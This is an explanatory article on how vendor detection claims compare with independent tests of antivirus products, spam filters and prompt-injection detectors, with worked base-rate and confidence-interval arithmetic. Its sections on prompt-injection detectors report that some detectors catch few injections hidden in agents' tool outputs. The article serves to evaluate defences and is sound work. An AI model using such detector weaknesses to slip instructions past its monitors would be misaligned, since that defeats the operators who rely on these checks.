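# Vendor claims and independent tests of security filters: antivirus, web application firewalls, spam filters and prompt-injection detectors

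## What a detection rate measures and who produces it

A security filter classifies incoming items as malicious or benign and blocks those it classifies as malicious. Antivirus programs do this for files, spam filters for email, web application firewalls for requests to websites, and prompt-injection detectors for text sent to a language model. Few buyers can test such a product themselves, so they rely on its detection rate, the share of malicious test items that the filter flags. The vendor often measures this rate itself. Independent testers sometimes measure a very different rate for the same product, and the difference needs careful interpretation.

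### Four kinds of filter

An antivirus program inspects files, and usually the behaviour of running programs, and determines whether a file may open or a program may keep running. A miss lets in malware, which is software that can damage a computer, steal data from it or mislead its user. A false alarm removes a legitimate program, perhaps one that a business needs.

A spam filter examines an email, including its sender details, links and attachments, then delivers it to the inbox, moves it to a junk folder or returns it to the sender. A missed advertisement wastes a few seconds, but a missed phishing message, which poses as a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money, can cause a company to lose control of its accounts. A false positive can put an invoice or a job offer in a junk folder that the recipient may never open, while the sender assumes it arrived.

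A web application firewall (WAF) inspects each request before it reaches a website, including the address, form fields and cookies, and either passes it on or refuses it. If the WAF misses an attack, the attacker can try to exploit any weaknesses in the site's own code. If it refuses a harmless request, a customer's order can fail, and the site's owner may never hear about it.

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. A prompt-injection detector is a classifier placed before the model to flag such text; vendors also sell it as a guardrail or an AI firewall. A block by the detector is final because the text never reaches the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) contrasts this with a model's own refusal, which a legitimate user can sometimes resolve by rephrasing. Errors do more harm when the model is an agent,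 which calls tools such as email search or a payment service. A missed injection may then lead to an action, and a false alarm may stop the user's task. In one false alarm reported in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), the detector PIGuard gave an injection score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message confirming that it had updated a password.

### The measures, from one table of counts

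All but one of the common measures of a filter are calculated from four counts. Suppose a tester runs a filter on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign items, and the filter then screens 100,000 items of live traffic, including 100 attacks.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 970 | 97 |
| Malicious, let through | 30 | 3 |
| Benign, flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Benign, let through | 990 | 98,901 |

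The detection rate, which researchers also call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the filter flags: 970 / (970 + 30), or 97%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the filter wrongly flags: 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%. Because the detection rate counts only malicious items, a filter that flags everything scores 100%. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a detection rate quoted without a false positive rate.

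Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. In the test set it is 970 / (970 + 10), or 99%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.98 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign items correctly let through, (97% + 99%) / 2 = 98%. It is used because plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when attacks are rare. On the live traffic in the table, this filter has an accuracy of 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% of a filter that never flags anything.

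The exception is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most filters compute a score for each item and flag the items above a threshold, which the maker or the buyer sets. AUC is calculated from the scores and is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one. If three malicious items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious item has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

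AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking quality, which AUC measures, from the quality of a deployed filter's allow-or-block decisions. A detector can rank well and still be unfit for use because every threshold that catches enough attacks also blocks too many legitimate prompts.

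### When attacks are rare

The live-traffic column has the same detection rate and the same false positive rate as the test set. Only the base rate, the share of real traffic that is malicious, has changed, from one item in two to one in 1,000. The filter now raises 97 true alarms and 999 false ones, so precision is 97 / 1,096. About 9% of its alarms are real. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the general formula is

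precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

and for small b the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny too. F1 falls along with precision, from 0.98 to 0.16. Detection rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy stay where they were, and so does AUC. That makes them good measures for comparing filters across tests, and poor guides to what a filter will be like to live with.

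Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. One record in 50,000 is then malicious. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, whereas raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. False alarms therefore limit such a system's usefulness far more than misses do. Axelsson added that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, but the evidence for this came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security. A filter that blocks automatically has no operator to ignore its alarms,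 so its false alarms harm the people whose files, messages or requests it blocks.

In recent measurements of AI filters, precision falls as attacks become rarer, closely matching the arithmetic. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained has an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. At its chosen threshold, its precision is 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an injection, 0.431 at one in 100 and 0.070 at one in 1,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that produces about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks make up 2% of the total. Precision also depends on which benign items the tester picked, because the false positive rate is an average over them. At the same 2%, this detector's precision is 0.117 against ordinary benign runs and 0.039 against runs chosen because they are hard to tell from attacks.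 A precision figure therefore needs to be reported with the base rate and a description of the benign items.

A filter with 9% precision can still be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence against impersonation that stops 90% of attacks, where one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. Precision is 8.3% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 47.4% at 0.1%. Whether 8.3% is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each leads to a call back to the customer before a large transfer, but not if each cuts off a routine call. Checking only high-value decisions also helps, since attacks are likely to be a larger share of those. The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption that suits some markets better than others. Unwanted mail makes up a large part of all email, for example, so false positives lower a spam filter's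 precision much less. For most deployments nobody knows the base rate precisely, so it is more honest to give precision for a range of plausible base rates than for a single one.

### How far to trust a measured rate

A test samples the attacks that exist, so the rate it yields carries sampling error. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that in 95% of repeated tests it would contain the true rate. The textbook version takes the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, and it fails just where filter vendors like to be, near 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that with a perfect score the textbook interval shrinks to zero width, as if the test had proved perfection, and that close to a perfect score it can run past 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both faults. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US National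 Institute of Standards and Technology, includes the method. For a measured rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a filter catches 970 of 1,000 samples, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate is 95.7% to 97.9%. If it catches 97 of 100, the rate is the same but the interval is 91.5% to 99.0%. Two products that score 94% and 97% on 100 samples each may well be equally good.

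If a filter misses nothing in n trials, a simpler formula, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on its true miss rate at about 3/n. For 300 trials that is 1%. A filter that misses 1% of attacks would catch 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the usual cutoff for ruling a rate out. (The Wilson formula gives a limit of 1.3%, mainly because it leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end, while the rule of three leaves 5% at one end.) *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that record no side effects, and also recommends checking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The same check matters for filters, because 300 easy attacks are weak evidence about hard ones.

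The rule of three matters even more for false positives, because when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Liu ran a Horizon-Labs detector on 339 harmless tool outputs and recorded no false alarms. By that rule, its true false positive rate could still be almost 0.9%. At that rate, if one item in 1,000 were an attack, about nine in ten alarms would be false. The detector flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless outputs from another source.

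All of these intervals assume that the test items are independent draws from the traffic of interest. A corpus, the collection of malicious and benign items in a test, often contains many variants of a few attacks, so it carries less information than the same number of independent items would. The intervals also don't account for error from testing on items unlike the traffic of interest.

### Who ran the test

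The least independent kind of test is self-evaluation, which the product's maker designs, runs and publishes. Such a test can be careful and correct, but outsiders often cannot check it. Shire and Kim note that the makers of two freely downloadable prompt-injection detectors report scores on private test sets, which nobody else can run.

In a commissioned test, a vendor orders and pays for a test that an outside laboratory runs. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian antivirus laboratory, says on its *Funding* page that it labels commissioned tests and names whoever ordered them. Its *Single Product Tests and Reviews* shows, for example, that Avast commissioned a 2022 test of phishing protection and Microsoft commissioned one on the theft of stored passwords. The laboratory's staff handle the samples and count the results, which removes one source of bias, but the vendor may still help choose which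 product and threat the test covers.

A non-commissioned test is one that no vendor ordered, though vendors may take part in it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of testers and vendors, sets the terms of taking part for antivirus products in its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). A "participant" vendor must disclose any material difference between the product under test and the product on sale, and in return may audit how the laboratory has configured its product and comment on the results. An "included" vendor has not agreed to these terms, but the laboratory tests its product anyway. A vendor may ask to be left out, and the laboratory may refuse. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) covers a test of eight Windows products by the laboratory MRG Effitas. Avast and Avira were participants,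 and the other six vendors, among them Microsoft and Bitdefender, were included. AMTSO adds that included vendors may still have dealt with the laboratory in other ways.

Tests without vendor cooperation are most common where the products are free to download. Liu, at a Japanese university, took fifteen prompt-injection detectors, largely from a public model repository, and ran each one as its documentation prescribes. No vendor contributed to the corpus or the write-up. This approach has weaknesses too. Liu could not test another detector because its maker did not grant access, and a tester working from documentation alone can set a product up wrongly, a mistake the vendor could catch. Independence removes a motive for flattering results, but it does not ensure a good corpus or a correct configuration.

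### The gap, and why subtraction misleads

The gap is the difference between a vendor's reported result and an independent result for the same product. Subtracting one from the other is valid only if both use the same metric and come from comparable versions, settings and corpora.

A vendor and a tester can publish different figures for the same results because they use different metrics. The four counts in the table give a detection rate of 97%, a balanced accuracy of 98% and a precision of 99%, so a vendor could advertise 99% and a tester publish 97% without disagreeing. Differences between product versions are a less obvious problem. Antivirus makers update their products constantly, so AMTSO requires a test plan to state which versions and configurations the tester will use, and the MRG Effitas listing identifies Microsoft's product as version 4.18.26070.9.

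Differences in settings and corpus can change a detection rate far more, even between two outside testers. Shire and Kim measured a detection rate of 85.8% for version 2 of ProtectAI's detector, while Liu measured between 0.5% and 10.1%, depending on the corpus. Shire and Kim tested the detector on prompts at its default threshold, where it also flagged 21.6% of a set of benign prompts chosen to resemble attacks. Liu set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% and tested mostly on the output of agents' tools.

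A filter's detection rate can depend heavily on the test corpus. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark built from emails, tables and code questions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents carrying out tasks. The tester, the metric and the 1% false positive rate were the same in both cases. The Wilson intervals run from about 94% to 96% and from about 1% to 4%, so sampling error does not explain the 93-point difference. A vendor who quoted the BIPIA figure and a critic who quoted the AgentDojo figure would both be reporting a correct measurement.

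A small gap between a vendor's detection rate and an independent one can matter more than it seems. A claimed 99.9% and an independently measured 99.0% differ by less than one percentage point, but if both figures hold for comparable attacks, the buyer will see ten times as many misses as the vendor's figure implies.

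## Antivirus: vendor figures, laboratory results and field studies

Outside laboratories have tested antivirus products for decades, and the leading products now go through several tests a year. Vendors' and laboratories' figures mostly agree, usually at well over 95%. They differ more from the results of the few studies that have followed real people using protected computers. Both sets of results can be right because laboratories and field studies count different things.

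### A laboratory test, step by step

AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test imitates a person browsing the web on a Windows computer. The laboratory runs it with the University of Innsbruck, according to AV-Comparatives' *How does the Real-World Protection Test differ from "traditional" static on-demand detection*.

AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a crawler that continuously searches for malicious web addresses to use in the test, including links in spam. Staff also search by hand, and outside researchers under contract supply more on days when these searches find too few. According to AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026), the laboratory evaluates several tens of thousands of addresses a year but rejects most of them, including duplicates, sites it has already used, sites that vanish, and "grey" items that are not clearly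 malicious. It also excludes many exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw to run code, because they fail on a fully updated computer.

Since the start of 2026, the final set has contained 100 cases a month. The laboratory begins with slightly more, then removes cases that every product caught, oldest first, until 100 remain. This leaves the number of misses unchanged but slightly lowers every product's percentage, so scores from 2026 are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

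Each product runs at its default settings on an identical machine with full internet access, and the testers update it before every case. Their software then opens the same address on all the machines at once. A product can block the address, stop the download, delete the file or shut down the program once it is running. If the malware does run, the testers wait several minutes, because some products detect malicious behaviour only as it happens and then reverse the damage. Separate monitoring software records changes to files, system settings, running programs and network traffic, so the verdict doesn't depend on the product's own reports.

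A case counts as blocked if the malware is not running at the end and has left no changes to the system. Otherwise the system counts as compromised. When a product asks the user what to do, the testers always choose "Allow". If the product still stops the malware, it gets full credit. If it doesn't, the case is "user-dependent", which earns half credit in the laboratory's companion test of malicious files.

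To test for false alarms, the testers visit about 1,000 popular domains and install about 100 applications that download portals list as popular, new or recommended. They also include a few clean files that were disputed in earlier months. A product with too many false alarms gets a lower award.

The companion test, AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), covers malware already on the disk or arriving from a USB stick or network drive. In March 2026 the testers scanned 10,000 samples with the computer offline, scanned them again online, and then ran whatever the product had not flagged. This produces three rates for the same product on the same files, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them as its detection rate. Panda detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online, and it had protected the computer from 99.17% once the unflagged samples were run. Microsoft's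 rates were 89.2%, 98.1% and 99.93%.

### How AV-TEST and SE Labs differ

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, reports new attacks separately from widespread malware. In May and June 2026, AV-TEST (2026) ran McAfee's Total Protection 1.37 against 224 new web and email threats and 11,772 widespread samples discovered in the previous four weeks. The product stopped all of them. That was barely better than average, since the industry averages were 99.9% and 100%. (AV-Comparatives states on its methodology page that it uses many more cases per month than any similar test. At 100 a month, that no longer holds against AV-TEST's 224 over two months.)

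AV-TEST converts its results into points, up to six for protection and 18 overall. In its *Protection packages put to an endurance test*, which ran from March to August 2025, five of twelve products earned all 18 points and another five earned 17.8. Scores like these can confirm that a product is competent, but they help little in choosing among the top ten.

SE Labs, based in London, uses far fewer attacks and follows each one further. *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) reports how eleven products handled 75 general attacks, taken from email and websites that were live at the time, and 25 targeted ones. In the targeted attacks, testers try to gain access, copy a document, obtain administrator rights and then use those rights. The product loses more points the further they get. It earns more for blocking a threat outright than for letting it run and cleaning up afterwards.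 SE Labs describes the weights as its own opinion and invites readers to apply different ones to the raw counts.

Of the 1,080 points available, 400 are for protection and 680 are for not blocking legitimate software and websites, with larger penalties for blocking popular ones. Malwarebytes protected the computer in 99 of 100 attacks but blocked three legitimate items, and it scored 94% overall. Scanguard protected the computer in only 94 attacks but blocked nothing legitimate, and it scored 95%. Scanguard received the top award, AAA, and Malwarebytes received the next one down. The heavy weight on legitimate items is defensible because false alarms accumulate quickly when attacks are rare. But a buyer who mistakes the total score for a detection rate will choose Scanguard, which let through six attacks, over Malwarebytes, which let through one.

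### Results from spring 2026

The table shows counts for six products that both AV-Comparatives and SE Labs tested. The two laboratories used slightly different editions of Panda's product.

| Product | Misses in 10,000 files (AV-Comparatives, March) | False alarms (AV-Comparatives, March) | General attacks stopped, of 75 (SE Labs, April–June) | Targeted attacks stopped, of 25 (SE Labs) | Legitimate items blocked, of 100 (SE Labs) |
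|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Premium | 3 | 2 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| McAfee Total Protection | 3 | 14 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Microsoft Defender | 7 | 3 | 75 | 22 | 0 |
| TotalAV Premium | 2 | 19 | 70 | 24 | 2 |
| Malwarebytes Premium | 41 | 23 | 74 | 25 | 3 |
| Panda Dome | 83 | 54 | 74 | 22 | 0 |

These are snapshots. SE Labs published a further round on 12 November 2026, according to AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

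Kaspersky did well on every measure. The other products' results varied a good deal between laboratories. TotalAV tied for the fewest misses among the twenty products in AV-Comparatives' file test, yet it stopped the fewest general attacks of the eleven products that SE Labs tested. Malwarebytes was one of two products to stop all of SE Labs' targeted attacks, but AV-Comparatives gave it the lowest of its four award levels. Panda and Sophos received SE Labs' highest award and AV-Comparatives' lowest in the same spring.

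Panda raised 54 false alarms in the AV-Comparatives test and none in the SE Labs test, but these results do not necessarily conflict. By the rule of three, no errors in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a home user opens far more than 100 harmless files and pages. SE Labs also drew 80 of its 100 legitimate items from the high and medium bands of popularity, where a vendor is most likely to have noticed a mistake already. The AV-Comparatives report does not give the size of its clean set, so its false-alarm counts cannot be converted into rates.

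The counts are also safer to use than the written summaries that accompany them. SE Labs writes in its conclusion that four products missed one or two of the general threats, but its chart shows four misses for Scanguard and five for TotalAV.

Targeted attacks succeeded far more often than general ones. Across all eleven products SE Labs tested, 26 of 275 targeted attacks succeeded (9.5%), compared with 11 of 825 general attacks (1.3%). Webroot accounts for ten of the 26, but the rate without it is still 6.4%. Microsoft scored 97% overall by stopping every general attack and 22 of 25 targeted ones (88%, with a Wilson interval of 70% to 96%). Its overall score would have been lower if SE Labs had used a larger share of targeted attacks.

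### Which differences are larger than chance

All the products in a test face the same attacks, so only the attacks that one product stopped and another missed can separate the two. If the products were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. (This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind.)

At SE Labs, Kaspersky missed no attacks and Microsoft missed three. If the two products were equally good, all three misses would fall on the same product one time in four, so this is no evidence of a real difference. For Panda's four misses, the chance is one in eight. It drops below the usual 5% cutoff only at six misses, where it is one in 32. The test therefore cannot separate Kaspersky from the seven products behind it, although it gives some reason to rank the bottom three lower. Even that ranking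 needs caution, because eleven products make 55 pairs, and a few pairs can be expected to look different by luck.

The Real-World test has a similar problem. In the MalwareTips forum thread *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, users quote protection rates of 99% for Microsoft and 98.5% for ESET over 400 cases, which means four misses and six. Whether or not the two products missed the same cases, a gap this large would arise by chance at least half the time. AV-Comparatives groups products with similar results into clusters and treats all members of a cluster as equally effective, provided their false alarms are below average. This is sensible, but close results can still fall on either side of a cluster boundary, and one forum user notes that these two did. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft, but not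 ESET, among the seven products with the top award.

With 10,000 samples, the file test can detect smaller differences, but it still can't rank the leading products. TotalAV missed two files and Microsoft missed seven, which could be luck. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 6% to 18% of the time, depending on how many of the missed files were the same. Products in the top cluster missed at most nine files (a score of 99.91%), while all the others missed at least 41 (99.59%), and that gap is far too large to be chance.

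The top cluster is also less varied than it seems, because its fourteen products run on seven detection engines, according to AV-Comparatives' list of vendors that license another company's technology. For example, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE use Bitdefender's engine, and AVG and Norton use Avast's. Products that share an engine can still behave differently. TotalAV and Fortect both use Avira's, but TotalAV raised 19 false alarms and Fortect raised ten.

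Sampling error cannot explain the disagreement between the laboratories over TotalAV, because a product that really missed two files in 10,000 would almost never miss five attacks in 75. The age of the threats may partly explain it. SE Labs downloads its general threats on the day of the test, while AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March, which gave vendors about a month to learn about them. Age is probably not the whole explanation, because TotalAV also earned a top award in the Real-World test, which uses live web addresses.

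### Why vendors and laboratories agree

Antivirus vendors commonly advertise a laboratory's result instead of their own measurements. Emsisoft, for example, reports that its business product blocked all 360 malware samples in a May 2026 test by the Polish laboratory AVLab. Because this claim is AVLab's own result, comparing the two would show no gap. By the rule of three, the product's true miss rate on similar malware could still be about 0.8%.

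SE Labs lets its partner organisations use its award logos in marketing, and also gives them consultancy and detailed test data. The logos can make products look more alike than their test results do. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that fifteen of sixteen business products won AV-Comparatives' approval in July 2026. The requirements included at least 90% in both the file test and the Real-World test, so a product could miss one threat in ten and still qualify.

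A vendor can also choose which laboratory to quote. From the spring results, Panda could advertise its AAA award from SE Labs, and TotalAV its 99.98% from AV-Comparatives. A buyer who saw only that claim would not expect the product's result at the other laboratory, so when a vendor's page cites one test, it helps to check how the product did in the tests the page omits.

Vendors can also influence their scores before publication. In another MalwareTips thread, *AVLab.pl Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test in March 2026*, a poster who writes as one of the testers says that early results are often worse than the published ones. Vendors review the samples they missed and show that some don't work, and the laboratory then removes those. The poster gives the example of a score rising from 98% to 99.8%. Removing broken samples is right, since a file that does nothing is no threat. But vendors have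 a reason to check only the samples they missed, so broken samples they "caught" are likely to stay in the set and inflate the final score. Not every vendor gets or takes the opportunity to dispute its results. TotalAV complained through AMTSO that SE Labs had not contacted it about the autumn test or let it dispute the findings.

### What happened on people's own laptops

Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba, Fernandez and colleagues (2013) modelled *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* on clinical trials of medical treatments. Fifty people used laptops in their everyday lives for four months. All the laptops ran the same antivirus product, along with software that recorded signs of infection and how the owner used the machine. The participants came in every month for checks and questionnaires.

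The antivirus product detected threats on 38% of the laptops, and on 20% of the laptops the researchers found malware or other unwanted software that it had missed. People who rated themselves more expert with computers were at greater risk, which the researchers had not expected. In the later *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018), the team presents the trial as a model for "computer security clinical trials".

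One laptop in five is a startling figure beside a laboratory score of 99%, but the two have different denominators. A laboratory divides by attacks, and the trial divided by people, each of whom might meet many attacks. If a product misses a share m of threats and a person meets k of them, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − m)^k

If an antivirus product misses 1% of threats, a person who meets 22 threats has about a 20% chance of infection. So a product could in principle stop 99% of attacks and still leave a fifth of its users infected.

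This probably does not explain the whole difference. The product raised an alarm on only 38% of the laptops, so most participants probably met few threats or none. If the infections all fell within that 38%, about half of those laptops were infected, and at a 1% miss rate each would have had to meet around 70 threats in four months to produce that many infections. It is more likely that the product missed well over 1% of what these people encountered. Some of the missed items were probably software that laboratories leave out of their tests, such as intrusive advertising software, which a tester looking for clear-cut malware may well discard as "grey".

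The trial had only 50 people and no group without antivirus software. The 95% confidence interval for the share with missed infections runs from 11% to 33%. The product is now more than a decade out of date, so the 20% is not an estimate for 2026. The trial was also too small to rank products. Researchers would need about 900 people per product to distinguish one that leaves 20% of its users infected from one that leaves 15%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Laboratories can rerun their tests every few months because the tests need no participants.

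### The charge that the tests are unrealistic

Botacin, Ceschin, de Geus and colleagues (2020) reviewed antivirus testing in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*. They objected that only a few organisations evaluate antivirus products, and that their tests often do little more than compare detection rates. As a result, two properties that matter to users get too little attention: response time (how long a new threat circulates before the product recognises it) and detection regression (when a product stops detecting a sample it used to detect).

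A single score cannot show how quickly a product learned to detect a file or whether it later stopped detecting it. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test of 10,000 files, a product that learned to recognise a file within an hour of its appearance would get the same credit as one that needed three weeks, though the second product's customers would have been exposed all that time. The laboratory could find regressions only by running the same files again later, and its reasonable practice of replacing old samples with recent ones makes this harder.

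The laboratories defend the realism of their tests mostly by pointing to how an attack arrives. In the introduction to its February–May 2026 report, reposted on a security forum by harlan4096 (2026), *AV-Comparatives* argues that its Real-World test is the most realistic way of judging protection, because every feature of a product can come into play. This is a fair answer to critics of older tests, which only scanned folders of inactive files. SE Labs makes a related argument about where a test begins and ends. If testers start by running malware directly, a product has no chance to block the email or website that delivered it. If they stop before any harm is done, a product that reacts to suspicious behaviour may never get to act.

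Both laboratories acknowledge limits in their tests. AV-Comparatives warns that a score of 100% covers only the samples in the test, and that malware also arrives by routes other than the web. SE Labs builds its targeted attacks from free, public hacking tools and writes no unique malware, so it sees no technical reason for any product to do poorly.

These results don't account for how people actually use their computers. AV-Comparatives assumes a user who keeps Windows fully updated, visits each malicious address once and clicks "Allow" at every prompt. Real users postpone updates, and some switch the protection off when it gets in their way. They also differ enormously in how many threats they meet. The laboratories hold all this constant because otherwise a difference between two products might only reflect a difference between their users. As a result, a buyer cannot work out from a 99%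 protection rate how likely their own computer is to be infected.

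## Spam and email filters: provider claims and measured catch rates

An email filter's catch rate depends on which messages are counted, even more than an antivirus result does. Most unwanted mail is bulk spam, sent in huge numbers of similar copies, so a filter that recognises one copy can usually stop the rest. Targeted attacks, which try to defraud one company, are rarer and harder to recognise. A filter can therefore stop 99.9% of all unwanted mail and still miss a third of targeted attacks. Providers tend to advertise the rate for all unwanted mail, while some laboratories test mainly with targeted attacks.

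### The TREC Spam Track

From 2005 to 2007, researchers compared spam filters at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that NIST runs. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes the procedure. The test software gave each filter one email at a time, in chronological order. The filter returned a verdict of spam or "ham" (legitimate mail) and a score for how likely the message was to be spam. After each verdict, the software gave the filter the correct answer, which human judges had determined.

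The order of messages matters because spam comes in campaigns. If a tester shuffles the mail, a filter may learn from the end of a campaign before it processes the beginning, which is impossible in real use. The instant correction was less realistic because it assumes a user who checks every message immediately and never makes a mistake. The 2006 round therefore added a test with delayed feedback (Virus Bulletin, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, 2007).

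The scores also showed how much spam a filter would miss at each false positive rate. In one run, the open-source filter SpamProbe missed 0.65% of spam at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 2.8% at 0.1% and about 15% at 0.01%, although the confidence interval for the last figure is 2% to 59%. The same filter could therefore have had a catch rate of about 99% or about 85%, depending on how much legitimate mail its owner was willing to lose.

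The organisers used both public and private corpora. Cormack (2007) explains in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* that participants ran their own filters on the public mail, but handed over their software for the organisers to run on the private mail. Anyone can reuse a public corpus to check a result or test a new filter, while a private corpus guards against filters that their makers have tuned to the test. In 2005, the open-source filter SpamBayes had broadly similar results on the public corpus and on two private ones. If tuning had been a serious problem, filters should have done noticeably better on the public mail. The result is therefore some evidence that the public corpus was a fair test, but it comes from a single filter that learned from corrections throughout the test.

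*TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) contains all 75,419 messages that reached one mail server over three months, two-thirds of them spam. Unlike most later tests, it therefore reflects the mix of mail on a real server.

### How VBSpam scores a filter

Virus Bulletin, a security publisher that also tests products, runs its VBSpam test on live mail. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) covers a 16-day round in May 2026. The testers sent each email to all the products in parallel and in real time, so the products had to classify spam from new campaigns while those campaigns were still under way. Three suppliers provided 97,781 spam messages, most of them from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to decoy addresses. The testers also sent 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters.

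The overall score combines both kinds of error:

final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false positive rate

The weighted false positive rate covers legitimate emails and newsletters, counting each newsletter as a fifth of an email. Blocking one legitimate email lowers a product's score by 0.42 points, as much as missing about 410 spam messages. This ratio comes from both the factor of five and the corpus, which contains about 82 times as much spam as legitimate mail.

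A product needs a final score of 98 for the basic award. The higher award, VBSpam+, requires a catch rate of at least 99.5%, no blocked legitimate emails and at most 2.5% of newsletters blocked. Both awards also require reasonably prompt delivery. The table shows six of the eleven products with public results.

| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails blocked, of 1,177 | Final score |
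|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 99.99% | 0 | 99.988 |
| Bitdefender GravityZone Premium | 99.982% | 99.94% | 0 | 99.982 |
| FortiMail | 99.950% | 99.95% | 0 | 99.950 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 99.52% | 0 | 99.217 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 2 | 92.118 |
| Rspamd (open-source) | 68.013% | 54.81% | 39 | 51.594 |

Eight products earned VBSpam+, Zoho Mail earned the basic award, and the two versions of Rspamd earned none. The differences near the top could easily be due to chance. NoSpamProxy, for example, missed 12 messages and Bitdefender about 18. Scores also change little between rounds. Bitdefender's catch rate was 99.979% in the March round, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026).

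The false positive results are less certain than the catch rates because they are based on far fewer messages. Nine products blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate emails. By the rule of three, their actual false positive rates could be as high as 0.25%. At that rate, a company that receives 1,000 legitimate emails a day would lose two or three of them.

About 11% of the spam contained a link to a phishing or malware site. All nine products that won an award caught more than 99.5% of these messages, so bulk phishing is not much harder to stop than other spam. The published results may overstate how well filters on the market perform. Răileanu and Luca note that vendors chose private testing for half of the products tested, and a vendor that expects a poor score has more reason to do so. The public results include neither Google nor Microsoft.

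### What the providers' percentages divide by

Google advertises that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. As worded, this is a share of all unwanted mail, so it mostly reflects bulk spam. The figure is believable for bulk spam, since seven of the eleven products in the VBSpam results also reached 99.9%. But outsiders cannot check it, and a provider can count only the misses it learns about. If a recipient never recognises an email as fraudulent, the provider may record it as legitimate.

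The email security company Proofpoint advertises still higher figures. Its *Seeing the Full Picture* gives a detection rate of 99.999%, or one miss in 100,000 threats, and also reports about one missed threat in every 5 million messages. The second figure sounds fifty times better only because it counts harmless mail as well as threats. The two figures can describe the same misses if about 2% of all messages are threats.

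A filter with the 99.999% detection rate Proofpoint claims would be expected to miss about one message in VBSpam's corpus, where the best public result was 12 misses. This doesn't refute the claim, because Proofpoint measured the rate on its own customers' mail and may define a threat more narrowly than Virus Bulletin defines spam. Buyers therefore have no independent result to compare with the claim.

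### Microsoft's benchmark and its rivals' replies

In July 2025, Microsoft began publishing comparisons of Defender for Office 365, its email filter for businesses, with rival products. It used data on threats to its own customers rather than test messages. Some of these customers use only Defender, while others also use a secure email gateway, which filters mail before Defender does, or an add-on that scans for threats after Defender has finished. For the gateways, Microsoft counted missed threats per 1,000 users.

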